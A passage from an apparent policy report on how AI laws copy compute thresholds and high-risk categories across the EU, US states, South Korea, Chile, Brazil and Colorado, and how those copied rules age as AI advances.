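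The Commission has not publicly explained the delay in any detail, but one of several plausible reasons is concern about the US reaction. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Raising the threshold would make that accusation harder to rebut, because it would exempt Europe's only listed company from the heavier rules while the largest American models stayed under them. In mid-2025, the two models with estimates above 10^26 were both American.

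American officials eventually had to review their export limits every six months. The Commission has no such schedule for its threshold and has not used its power to change it in the more than two years since the Act entered into force.

### The case for leaving the number alone

Companies do need some stability, because they have to estimate a model's compute before they start a large training run, and the Commission estimates that reaching the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If the number changed every six months, a company might plan a run under one rule and finish it under another. But this is mostly an argument against lowering the threshold. Raising it would give no company new duties, though some would have spent money on compliance they turned out not to need.

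The argument about safety is stronger. Because training methods keep improving, the threshold already exempts more capable models than it used to. At the invented rate of improvement used above, a developer who spent 10^25 FLOP in August 2026 would get what had cost

10^25 × 3^2.65 ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

in December 2023. That is more than three times the compute behind Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model on Epoch AI's list from that time. If the best models of 2023 were worth regulating, it is hard to see why a better one should be exempt because even better ones now exist. The number of developers at this level is also growing, and a newcomer may have less experience with safety testing than the leading companies do.

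The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a threshold that covers a hundred or more models no longer singles out those comparable to the most advanced. Defenders of a fixed number can point out that companies have the right to contest the classification, which lets ordinary models out without exempting worrying ones. A company with a model just over 10^25 should by now find it fairly easy to show that the model falls short of the leaders. But Commission staff have to assess every such case, and a small team might find it quicker to change the number once.

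As another option, the chairs of the code's safety chapter suggested that the Commission keep 10^25 and announce that it will apply the extra duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. That would be quick and need no delegated act. But the number in the law would no longer show whom the EU regulated in practice, which could easily mislead a government that copied the article.

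## The 10^26 threshold, from a revoked US order to South Korea, California and New York

South Korea, California and New York use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The number comes from a US executive order issued in October 2023 and revoked less than 15 months later. All three adopted the threshold after the order was revoked.

### What the US order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about its training runs, how it protected them, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harmful things. The company did not need permission to train or release the model.

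The order required the Commerce Department to define which models had to be reported and to update that definition regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied only until the department issued its first definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the temporary threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. California and New York later copied the 10^26 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

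Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The limit for clusters was a speed, 10^20 operations per second, while the limit for models was a total. A cluster exactly at its limit and running at full speed would reach the limit for models in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum.

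The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model it lists from late 2023, used half that much training compute, so the threshold probably exempted every model then on the market and would have covered the next generation. The drafters may have wanted a stopgap and picked a round number just above the largest existing models, but this is a guess. The EU may have borrowed the number too, since the Spanish presidency's draft of the AI Act used 10^26 four weeks after the order, before negotiators lowered the threshold to 10^25.

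President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda, most of them on unrelated subjects. The new order did not replace the threshold.

### How the number reached South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, while the US order was still in force. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked the order, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of very large models to manage safety risks but leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree.

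The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for the Act, published a draft decree on 8 September 2025 and opened a formal consultation on 12 November. Two days after the consultation closed, the ministry said it would keep the draft largely unchanged (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*).

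The November notice, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites overseas trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard", as the reason for its choice of threshold. The US order had been revoked almost ten months earlier.

The ministry may not have been referring to the US order. An annex to the same notice gives California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed six weeks earlier, as its example of a law that uses 10^26. But the September drafts, described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, already used that figure three weeks before Newsom signed, when the California and New York texts were still bills. The ministry probably took the number from the order or from one of these bills, then cited California because that law was in place by November.

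### Which models the Korean decree covers

According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, South Korea's decree covers a system only if it meets three conditions: its training used at least 10^26 operations, it applies cutting-edge AI technology, and it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, also says that a model must meet all the criteria, and includes effects on life and safety in the last one. Some summaries mention only compute, including one by the law firm Cooley that relied on the ministry's notice of the draft.

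The condition about cutting-edge technology could keep the rule from ageing as badly as a compute threshold alone. A model that uses 10^26 operations in 2029 will probably be ordinary, and the ministry could exclude it without changing the decree. But a company cannot tell from its own records whether its model is covered.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. This is surprising because Epoch AI's estimates put both Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above 10^26. The government may have distrusted such estimates or thought that these models failed one of the other conditions. Grok-3 was nearly a year old by then and perhaps no longer counted as cutting-edge, but the government would also have had to rule out every newer model.

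Korean officials also described their safety duties for the most advanced models as a world first. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet enforce them, and California's law had been in force for three weeks.

### Korean duties and suspended fines

A developer whose model meets the criteria must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing them, and send the results to the ministry. The ministry's guidelines, as Eichen describes them, are more specific but not legally binding. Under them, developers should update their risk assessments every quarter, using staff who are independent of the development and marketing teams. They should report a serious incident within 24 hours and send follow-up reports, and should submit their safety documents within three months of determining that a model qualifies.

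A company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on these duties. The Korean guidelines' examples include changing where a system is deployed in a way that expands its use. They might therefore cover a company that gives a model new tools without retraining it, at least if the model itself meets the criteria. The EU's guidelines don't cover that case.

The penalties are small, with fines capped at 30 million won, about $20,000. Jie reports that the ministry will impose them only on companies that ignore an order to correct a violation. The ministry has also suspended most fines and investigations for at least a year from January 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations.

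Officials told reporters they might extend the suspension, depending on international standards and market conditions. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, argues instead for phasing in enforcement and raising the fines, because the current ones would mean little to most medium-sized or large companies. But in a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply, though few start-ups are likely to train a model near the 10^26 threshold.

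### A total, not a speed

Several English accounts wrongly describe the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. The English version of the ministry's November notice makes this mistake in its main text but gives the figure correctly in the annex. Eichen's article repeats the error, and Lee's article has a footnote defining FLOPs as the number of calculations a computer performs in one second.

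The decree counts operations over the whole of training. The draft guidelines that Baker Botts summarises let companies work out the total from a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate or the logs of the hardware they used.

A computer performing 10^26 operations per second would be a million times as fast as a cluster at the US order's reporting limit. No such computer exists, so a company that took the wrong unit literally would conclude that the rule could never apply to it.

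### California's vetoed bill

California first tried to use the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill's wording shows that it drew on the US order, since both set the limit in "integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 and New York's current law use the same phrase, while the EU and Korean thresholds mention only floating-point operations.

According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, SB 1047 covered a model only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the compute figure. The bill therefore copied both the order's number and its approach of setting a temporary threshold that an agency would later replace.

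The cost test would have moved the effective threshold upwards as computing became cheaper. For 10^26 operations, $100 million works out at

10^8 / 10^26 = 10^-18 dollars per operation,

or $1 for every 10^18 operations. A chip that manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. A model trained with just over 10^26 operations would therefore have met the cost test only if such a chip rented for about $1.44 an hour or more. At half that price, the developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

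After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he received a report from an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to reflect its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. At that stage, SB 53 had the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but no test based on money.

### What SB 53 kept and changed

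Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a move away from telling developers how to operate and towards making them disclose what they do.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they must not retaliate against certain employees who raise safety concerns. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model can pass the threshold after its original training run.

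The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using models internally. Only these companies face the law's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

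A revenue test is simpler than SB 1047's cost test and does not depend on the price of computing, but a company with little revenue can still raise enough money from investors to train a very capable model. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation. For now, it wanted to track the most advanced models and avoid burdening smaller companies.

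### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the 10^26 threshold, although Davis Wright Tremaine's summary says the definitions are "to be updated annually".

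Under the law, the department should consider whether the test is simple, whether outsiders can verify the result, and whether a developer can tell, ideally before training a model, if the law will apply. Compute meets these standards fairly well, but tests of what a model can do are harder to apply before the model exists.

The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. This would have been straightforward if the US order had survived and the Commerce Department had turned its compute threshold into a regulation. Instead, the federal government has moved away from using compute as the measure. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of models selected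 for their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. Officials were to develop the benchmarks in secret.

California probably does not have to follow that definition, because a voluntary programme is neither a law nor a regulation. A classified test would also conflict with the aim of letting outsiders check which models are covered.

### New York's switch to California's text

New York's legislature first wrote a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect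 on 1 January 2027.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares both versions of New York's law with California's SB 53. The compute threshold is 10^26 in all three, but much of the rest changed.

| | RAISE as signed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial test | compute costs | revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
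| Separate rule for distilled models | yes | no | no |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | yes | no | no |
| Yearly independent audit | yes | no | no |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protections specific to AI developers | yes | no | yes |

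The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk almost word for word. Its opening findings are also adapted from California's. California's legislature declared that its state was "leading the world" in AI and hoped that AI would help with medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. New York's legislature made the same claim about its own state and kept the reference to wildfires.

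New York's legislators could learn almost nothing from California's experience with its law. They introduced the amendment on 8 January 2026, one week after SB 53 took effect, and the Senate passed it on 28 January by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, this was imitation, much like Washington's adoption of Utah's digital signature law. But New York left more time before its version applies, and by then companies will have had a year of practice with similar rules in California.

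The amendment also removed a rule for distilled models, which can fall below compute thresholds despite being highly capable. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model may acquire many of the same abilities with far less compute. The original act covered distilled versions of frontier models if the compute had cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Under the amended act, a distilled model is exempt unless its own training passes 10^26 operations.

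New York therefore gave up a more up-to-date definition to match an existing law. Cooley thinks companies can largely use one compliance programme for California and New York as a result, although New York has additional requirements, such as disclosing a large developer's owners. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), some safety advocates thought the amendments had weakened the act too much.

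New York's law omits California's yearly review of definitions. Starting in 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report, which may recommend changes to the law. The office also has broad power to make rules, but it probably cannot use that power to replace a number in the statute.

### Other states and federal preemption

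In October 2025, the law firm ZwillGen reported that other states were considering similar bills on frontier models. California and New York are the clearest examples of states that have enacted the 10^26 threshold. Colorado's AI law regulates high-risk uses and does not depend on a model's training compute.

In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed RAISE, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, but Skadden warned that the Justice Department might challenge New York's in court. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws with federal law.

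In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed with a draft bill. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It targets laws like SB 53 and RAISE. Developers of frontier models would instead face federal rules on transparency and incident reporting, with mandatory outside audits, according to EY's summary of the draft (2026). New York had removed its audit requirement less than three months earlier.

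None of this appears to have displaced the state laws so far. In late November 2026, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal preemption efforts (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith expects state laws to keep differing after the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

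### How dated the copied number is

Revoking the US order ended a US agency's responsibility for keeping the 10^26 threshold current, though it did not make the threshold itself any worse. Each jurisdiction that copied the threshold must now update its own version, which is easier for some than for others.

| | Where the number is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US order (revoked) | executive order | Commerce Department |
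| South Korea | presidential decree | the government |
| California | statute | the legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York | statute | the legislature, after any recommendations from 2028 |
| EU | statute | the Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

South Korea is probably in the best position to change its threshold. Shin & Kim reported that in May 2026 the ministry proposed other changes to the decree, on subjects such as public procurement, that were due to take effect only two months later. But an easy procedure may still go unused, as the Commission's power to change the EU threshold shows.

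The copied threshold of 10^26 is less outdated than the EU's 10^25. In October 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, which the jurisdictions that copied the US figure were already using or about to adopt. A country that had copied the AI Act instead would have a more outdated threshold, even though the Act is newer than the US order and still in force.

This was mostly luck. The followers happened to copy a threshold that started ten times as high as the EU's, and there is little sign that they chose 10^26 by working out which models it would cover. The Korean ministry mainly pointed to what other governments had done. The tenfold difference equals only 17 to 20 months of growth in training compute.

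When New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the 10^26 threshold should be about as outdated as 10^25 was in mid-2025. Epoch AI's figures fit this rough estimate. It counted about 30 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, and its central projection is about 30 above 10^26 when the law takes effect. The revenue test will exempt some of these models' developers from the heavier duties in California and New York, and Korea's extra conditions may exempt some of the models altogether. California's first review of its definitions is also due on 1 January 2027.

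## Laws and bills built on the AI Act's high-risk categories

Legislators in Chile, Brazil and perhaps Colorado borrowed the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which contains no compute threshold that could go out of date. By December 2026 none of their laws or bills had taken effect. The EU's own high-risk duties had not taken effect either, because the EU had postponed them.

### What the high-risk rules require

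The AI Act names particular uses in each of its eight high-risk areas. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must manage the system's risks, check the data for bias and keep technical documentation. It must also build in automatic logs and a way for a person to supervise and stop the system. Employers and other organisations that use the system have lighter duties. AI systems that serve as safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts, are also high-risk.

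A crude program that sorts job applications by keyword can have the same duties as a far more advanced one.

### Chile's two bills

Eight Chilean deputies filed the first bill on 24 April 2023, according to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The preamble, in Diario Constitucional's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), states that the bill is based on the European regulation. It also wrongly states that the European Parliament adopted that regulation in 2021; the Commission had only proposed it that year.

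The deputies evidently worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal. Their definition of AI lists the same three groups of programming techniques, almost word for word, including statistical methods that the Council had removed from its version in December 2022. The deputies wanted a definition that would last, but they put the list in the bill's second article, where only Congress could change it. The Commission had put its list in an annex that it could update.

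They also made the rules much stricter. Anyone who wanted to develop, sell, distribute or use any AI system in Chile would have needed permission from a national commission of unpaid members, which would have had 60 days to answer. Read literally, this would have applied to a student using a chatbot. The EU proposal required no such permission for ordinary systems.

The bill's preamble mentioned ChatGPT because a Colombian judge had used it in a ruling that January, but the bill had no rules for general-purpose models.

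President Gabriel Boric's government filed its own bill in May 2024, and Congress merged the two. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) names the AI Act of June 2024 as the main inspiration for the government's bill. The bill predates the Act by a month, so its drafters probably used the text that EU negotiators had agreed in December 2023. Santiago's chamber of commerce also lists UNESCO and OECD principles among the sources (CCS, 2025).

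The government dropped the deputies' system of permits. Semanario Local reported that companies would instead classify their own systems against an official list, without certification before sale. These rules are also less strict than the EU's, which require a formal assessment before a company can sell a high-risk system. The lower house then cut the bill from 32 articles to 18.

The EU text of December 2023 had a chapter on general-purpose models, but the Chilean bill does not seem to have one. Amunátegui and colleagues call this a basic design fault. They argue that nobody can classify a general-purpose model's risk by its function, a problem the EU's 2021 proposal also had. They compare a framework law for AI to a framework law for electricity, and would rather amend existing laws in areas such as banking and health.

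They also report that many of the bill's terms resemble European ones but have no equivalent in Chilean law. The EU already had established data protection rules to build on, whereas Chile passed its new data protection law only in 2024. The AI bill would give the agency created by that law a large new job without clearly giving it more money. Chile therefore looks more like the unreceptive transplants in Berkowitz and colleagues' study than the receptive ones, although legislators have had the chance to hear these objections before voting.

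### Chile's change of course

President José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in 2026, wants a different law. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, found the existing bill incongruous and was looking to the United States and Singapore. Her planned replacement would have no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) reported experts' warnings that the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

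Other officials in the government then raised technical and legal objections to the replacement, and a proposed tax break for technology companies worried the finance ministry (Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026)).

In November a Chilean Senate committee stopped waiting and unanimously approved the existing bill in principle, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. The bill still has four risk levels, stricter duties for AI used in employment, and fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or roughly $1.5 million. The Senate describes it as drawing on the EU law. The committee provisionally gave senators and the ministry until 4 December 2026 to propose amendments, so the European categories could still be removed.

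### Brazil's Bill 2338

Brazil's bill began with a commission of jurists that the Senate's president set up in 2022, according to the report by Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur. RedeGN, a Brazilian news site, described the jurists' draft as strongly inspired by the EU's proposal. Almada, a better source, relies on work by the legal scholars Beatriz Kira and Laura Schertel Mendes. He writes that the bill takes its framework from the AI Act but tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. The title of Kira and Mendes's article, "Brazil's Distinct Path in AI Regulation", suggests that they saw the bill as more than a copy.

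Like the EU's AI Act, Brazil's bill would ban some uses of AI and put the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Its drafters kept adapting it as the technology changed, and by the time the Senate passed it, they had added duties for general-purpose and generative systems, duties that the EU's 2021 proposal had lacked. Senators considered almost 200 amendments before approving the bill on 10 December 2024, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

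The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Chamber gave it to a special committee in May (Congresso em Foco, *Regulação da IA avança*). The committee had held twelve public hearings by the end of September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Chamber does not appear to have voted since. If the deputies amend the bill, the Senate has to consider it again.

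### Colorado's repealed act

The evidence that Colorado copied the EU is much weaker. Almada cites only a law firm for the claim. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act in May 2024, days before the Council gave the AI Act its final approval, though EU drafts had been public for three years.

Colorado's act and the EU AI Act both regulate "high-risk" systems and put duties on developers and on the businesses that use their systems. But Colorado's central requirement was a duty of reasonable care, a familiar idea in American negligence law, while the AI Act borrows heavily from EU product safety rules. Colorado's drafters may have taken the categories from Europe and based the duties on American law. Without a statement from one of them, it is better to treat the act as a possible example of borrowing.

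Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, that a federal lawsuit followed, and that the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer while a new law was pending. Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

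Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. It drops the 2024 law's duty of care and yearly impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Businesses will still have to tell people about the tools, keep records and provide for human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Neither law has separate rules for general-purpose models.

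Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, said of the 2024 law, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)).

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's agreement to delay its own rules among the concerns that led Colorado to set up a committee to revise the act. The agreement is unlikely to have been a factor, because EU negotiators reached it in May 2026, the same month Polis signed the resulting law. But the Commission had proposed the delay six months earlier, and Colorado's legislators may well have known about the proposal.

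| | Chile, deputies' bill (2023) | Chile, government bill (2024) | Brazil, Bill 2338 | Colorado, 2024 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of borrowing from the EU | the bill's preamble | Chilean scholars and the Senate | legal scholars | US lawyers |
| EU text it followed | 2021 proposal | probably the December 2023 agreement | 2021 proposal, at first | unclear |
| Main change | permits for every AI system | companies classify their own systems | stronger emphasis on rights | duty of reasonable care |
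| Rules for general-purpose models | no | apparently not | yes, by December 2024 | no |
| Status in December 2026 | merged into the 2024 bill | before the Senate | before the Chamber of Deputies | repealed before taking effect |

### The EU postpones its own rules

The EU had planned to start most of its duties for high-risk AI systems on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay covering software for analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported. Parliament and the Council agreed to a delay in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

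The regulation moved the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For systems built into regulated products, the start moved by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's 2021 proposal already listed recruitment, so by the time the hiring rules apply, the wait will have been

21 April 2021 to 2 December 2027 = 6 years, 7 months and 11 days.

That is more than a year longer than the delay for the copied rule in the hypothetical timeline at the start.

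The Commission's official reason was that companies lacked what they needed to comply. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems, and guidance and compliance tools were also late. Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that people blame the standards too much, because they are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. But the law can't work without national authorities to enforce it, and several member states had not fully set up theirs.

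The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo accepts that the standards are a problem but doubts that a delay solves it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". One of her objections is that the standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be almost useless in another. Companies also need independent bodies qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once, and few exist. The regulation lets one body do a combined assessment, but this helps only if enough bodies can do it.

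Raposo is probably right that the deeper problems will remain in December 2027. But enforcing the duties in August 2026 would have left companies guessing what compliance meant, so the delay has some value if the standards bodies use the extra time.

The delay can also increase the number of exempt systems, because the high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless the developer later changes the design significantly. Soares (2026) warns in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems could therefore stay outside the rules permanently. For example, an employer that buys screening software in 2027 might use an exempt system for many years if its design never changes significantly.

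Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the Commission's proposal did not change the risk categories or the main duties. A country that had copied the high-risk chapter in 2024 would therefore still have text close to the EU's. But if it had also copied the original start date of August 2026, its companies would now have to comply with European-style duties before any company in Europe did, and without the European standards.

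### How many legislatures copied the Act

In a study for CEPA, a policy institute, Anda Bologa found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the EU's AI Act. She also mentions Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the European one but, according to analysts, lacks the means to enforce them. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had all chosen lighter approaches. South Korea's law uses some of the EU's vocabulary but does not require heavy checks before release.

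Bologa's list leaves out Chile. It also describes Canada's bill as unfinished, although the bill had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Adding Chile and removing Canada leaves the total about the same.

Bologa collects several explanations. The Act combines product safety checks, rights assessments and voluntary codes in a way that even EU lawyers struggle to follow. Companies must pay for much of their compliance before they have sold anything. Nearly every government wants to protect privacy, but many see AI mainly as an opportunity, so the GDPR's success was a poor guide to how the AI Act would fare abroad.

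Almada divides the obstacles into friction and resistance. Many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to run such a system, even if they want one. The EU also has only limited powers over fundamental rights, so other countries may adopt stricter rules that a company complying with the AI Act would not automatically meet. Resistance can come from businesses that lobby against European-style rules or governments that want to develop their own. He wrote this in March 2025, before Colorado repealed its act and Chile's new government turned against the European model.

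The evidence suggests that copying is uncommon, at least for the high-risk rules as a whole, but it could increase. Bologa thinks a widely reported accident might lead politicians to look for a ready-made law, and the AI Act would be the obvious choice.

### What companies do

A July 2026 analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation seems to point the other way. It examined 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those citing the AI Act in their governance disclosures were headquartered outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

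The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. The number of companies outside the EU that cited it was therefore about

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96,

or roughly 3% of the whole sample. The foundation itself called the effect "not yet broad-based". Nearly 40% of these companies were in information technology, and about 35% were American.

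Hajdari writes that the companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. Many of these companies presumably sell there and are preparing to obey a law that binds them. Citing a law is also easier than complying with it. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to carry out the reviews.

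This kind of influence doesn't create outdated copies. A company in Texas that follows the AI Act for its European customers follows the current version, so its deadline for high-risk systems moved to December 2027 without a change in Texas law. If Texas had copied the Act into a statute, the old deadline would have stayed until legislators changed it. The survey is good evidence that the Act matters outside Europe, but it provides almost no evidence of how often legislatures copy it.

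### Hiring software, from scores to agents

Lawmakers might reasonably expect rules about uses to outlast rules about models, since employers will still be hiring people long after 10^25 FLOP has become a trivial amount of compute. Hiring is a good test of this expectation because all of these laws and bills cover it and hiring software has changed so much. The test can only examine the wording of the laws and bills, because no court or regulator has yet applied any of these high-risk duties.

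Suppose an employer buys a program in 2021 that scores each CV from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the top twenty. In 2026 the employer replaces it with an AI agent built for recruitment, which searches professional networks, writes to promising candidates, interviews them by chat, and rejects most of them.

The Chilean deputies' list of high-risk uses includes the selection and hiring of people for jobs. That wording covers both the scoring program and the agent, though the two products are five years apart. The deputies' old-fashioned list of programming techniques also still covers the agent, because it relies on machine learning as the scoring program did. By contrast, the EU's compute threshold had fallen far behind the largest training runs little more than a year after negotiators chose it.

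The duties that come with the category work less well for agents. The deputies' bill requires safeguards to ensure that the data going into a system is relevant to its purpose. This is manageable when the employer supplies a stack of CVs, but the agent finds its own information, and while checking where a candidate used to work it may come across her wedding photographs or an appeal to pay for her medical treatment. The bill also requires a button to stop the system, but pressing it can't undo 300 rejections the agent has already sent. Automatic logs become more useful, since they may be the only way to find out what the agent did.

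The deputies' permits would have aged worst of all. A permit lasted five years, but any substantial modification required a new application, with up to 60 days for an answer. A developer that made a substantial change every two months could have spent

6 × 60 = 360 days

of the year waiting. For scoring software with one big update a year, the same rule would have meant a two-month wait at most, unless the commission raised questions.

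Colorado's replacement law may last longer, because its remaining duties mostly concern the decision rather than how the software works. A candidate who is entitled to have a person review her rejection can use that right whether the rejection came from a score or an agent. But the agent also decides whom to contact, and the people it passes over may never learn about the job, so they have no rejection to ask anyone to review. It is unclear whether choosing whom to contact would count as materially influencing a hiring decision.

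Amunátegui and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to a product that nobody sold for hiring, like the general office agent discussed earlier. Laws can partly address this by putting duties on the employer, which knows it is hiring even if the developer doesn't. Colorado's old and new laws, the AI Act and the Chilean deputies' text all do this. An employer can give notice and have a person review decisions, but it usually can't examine the underlying model, as with the small recruitment firm in the earlier example.

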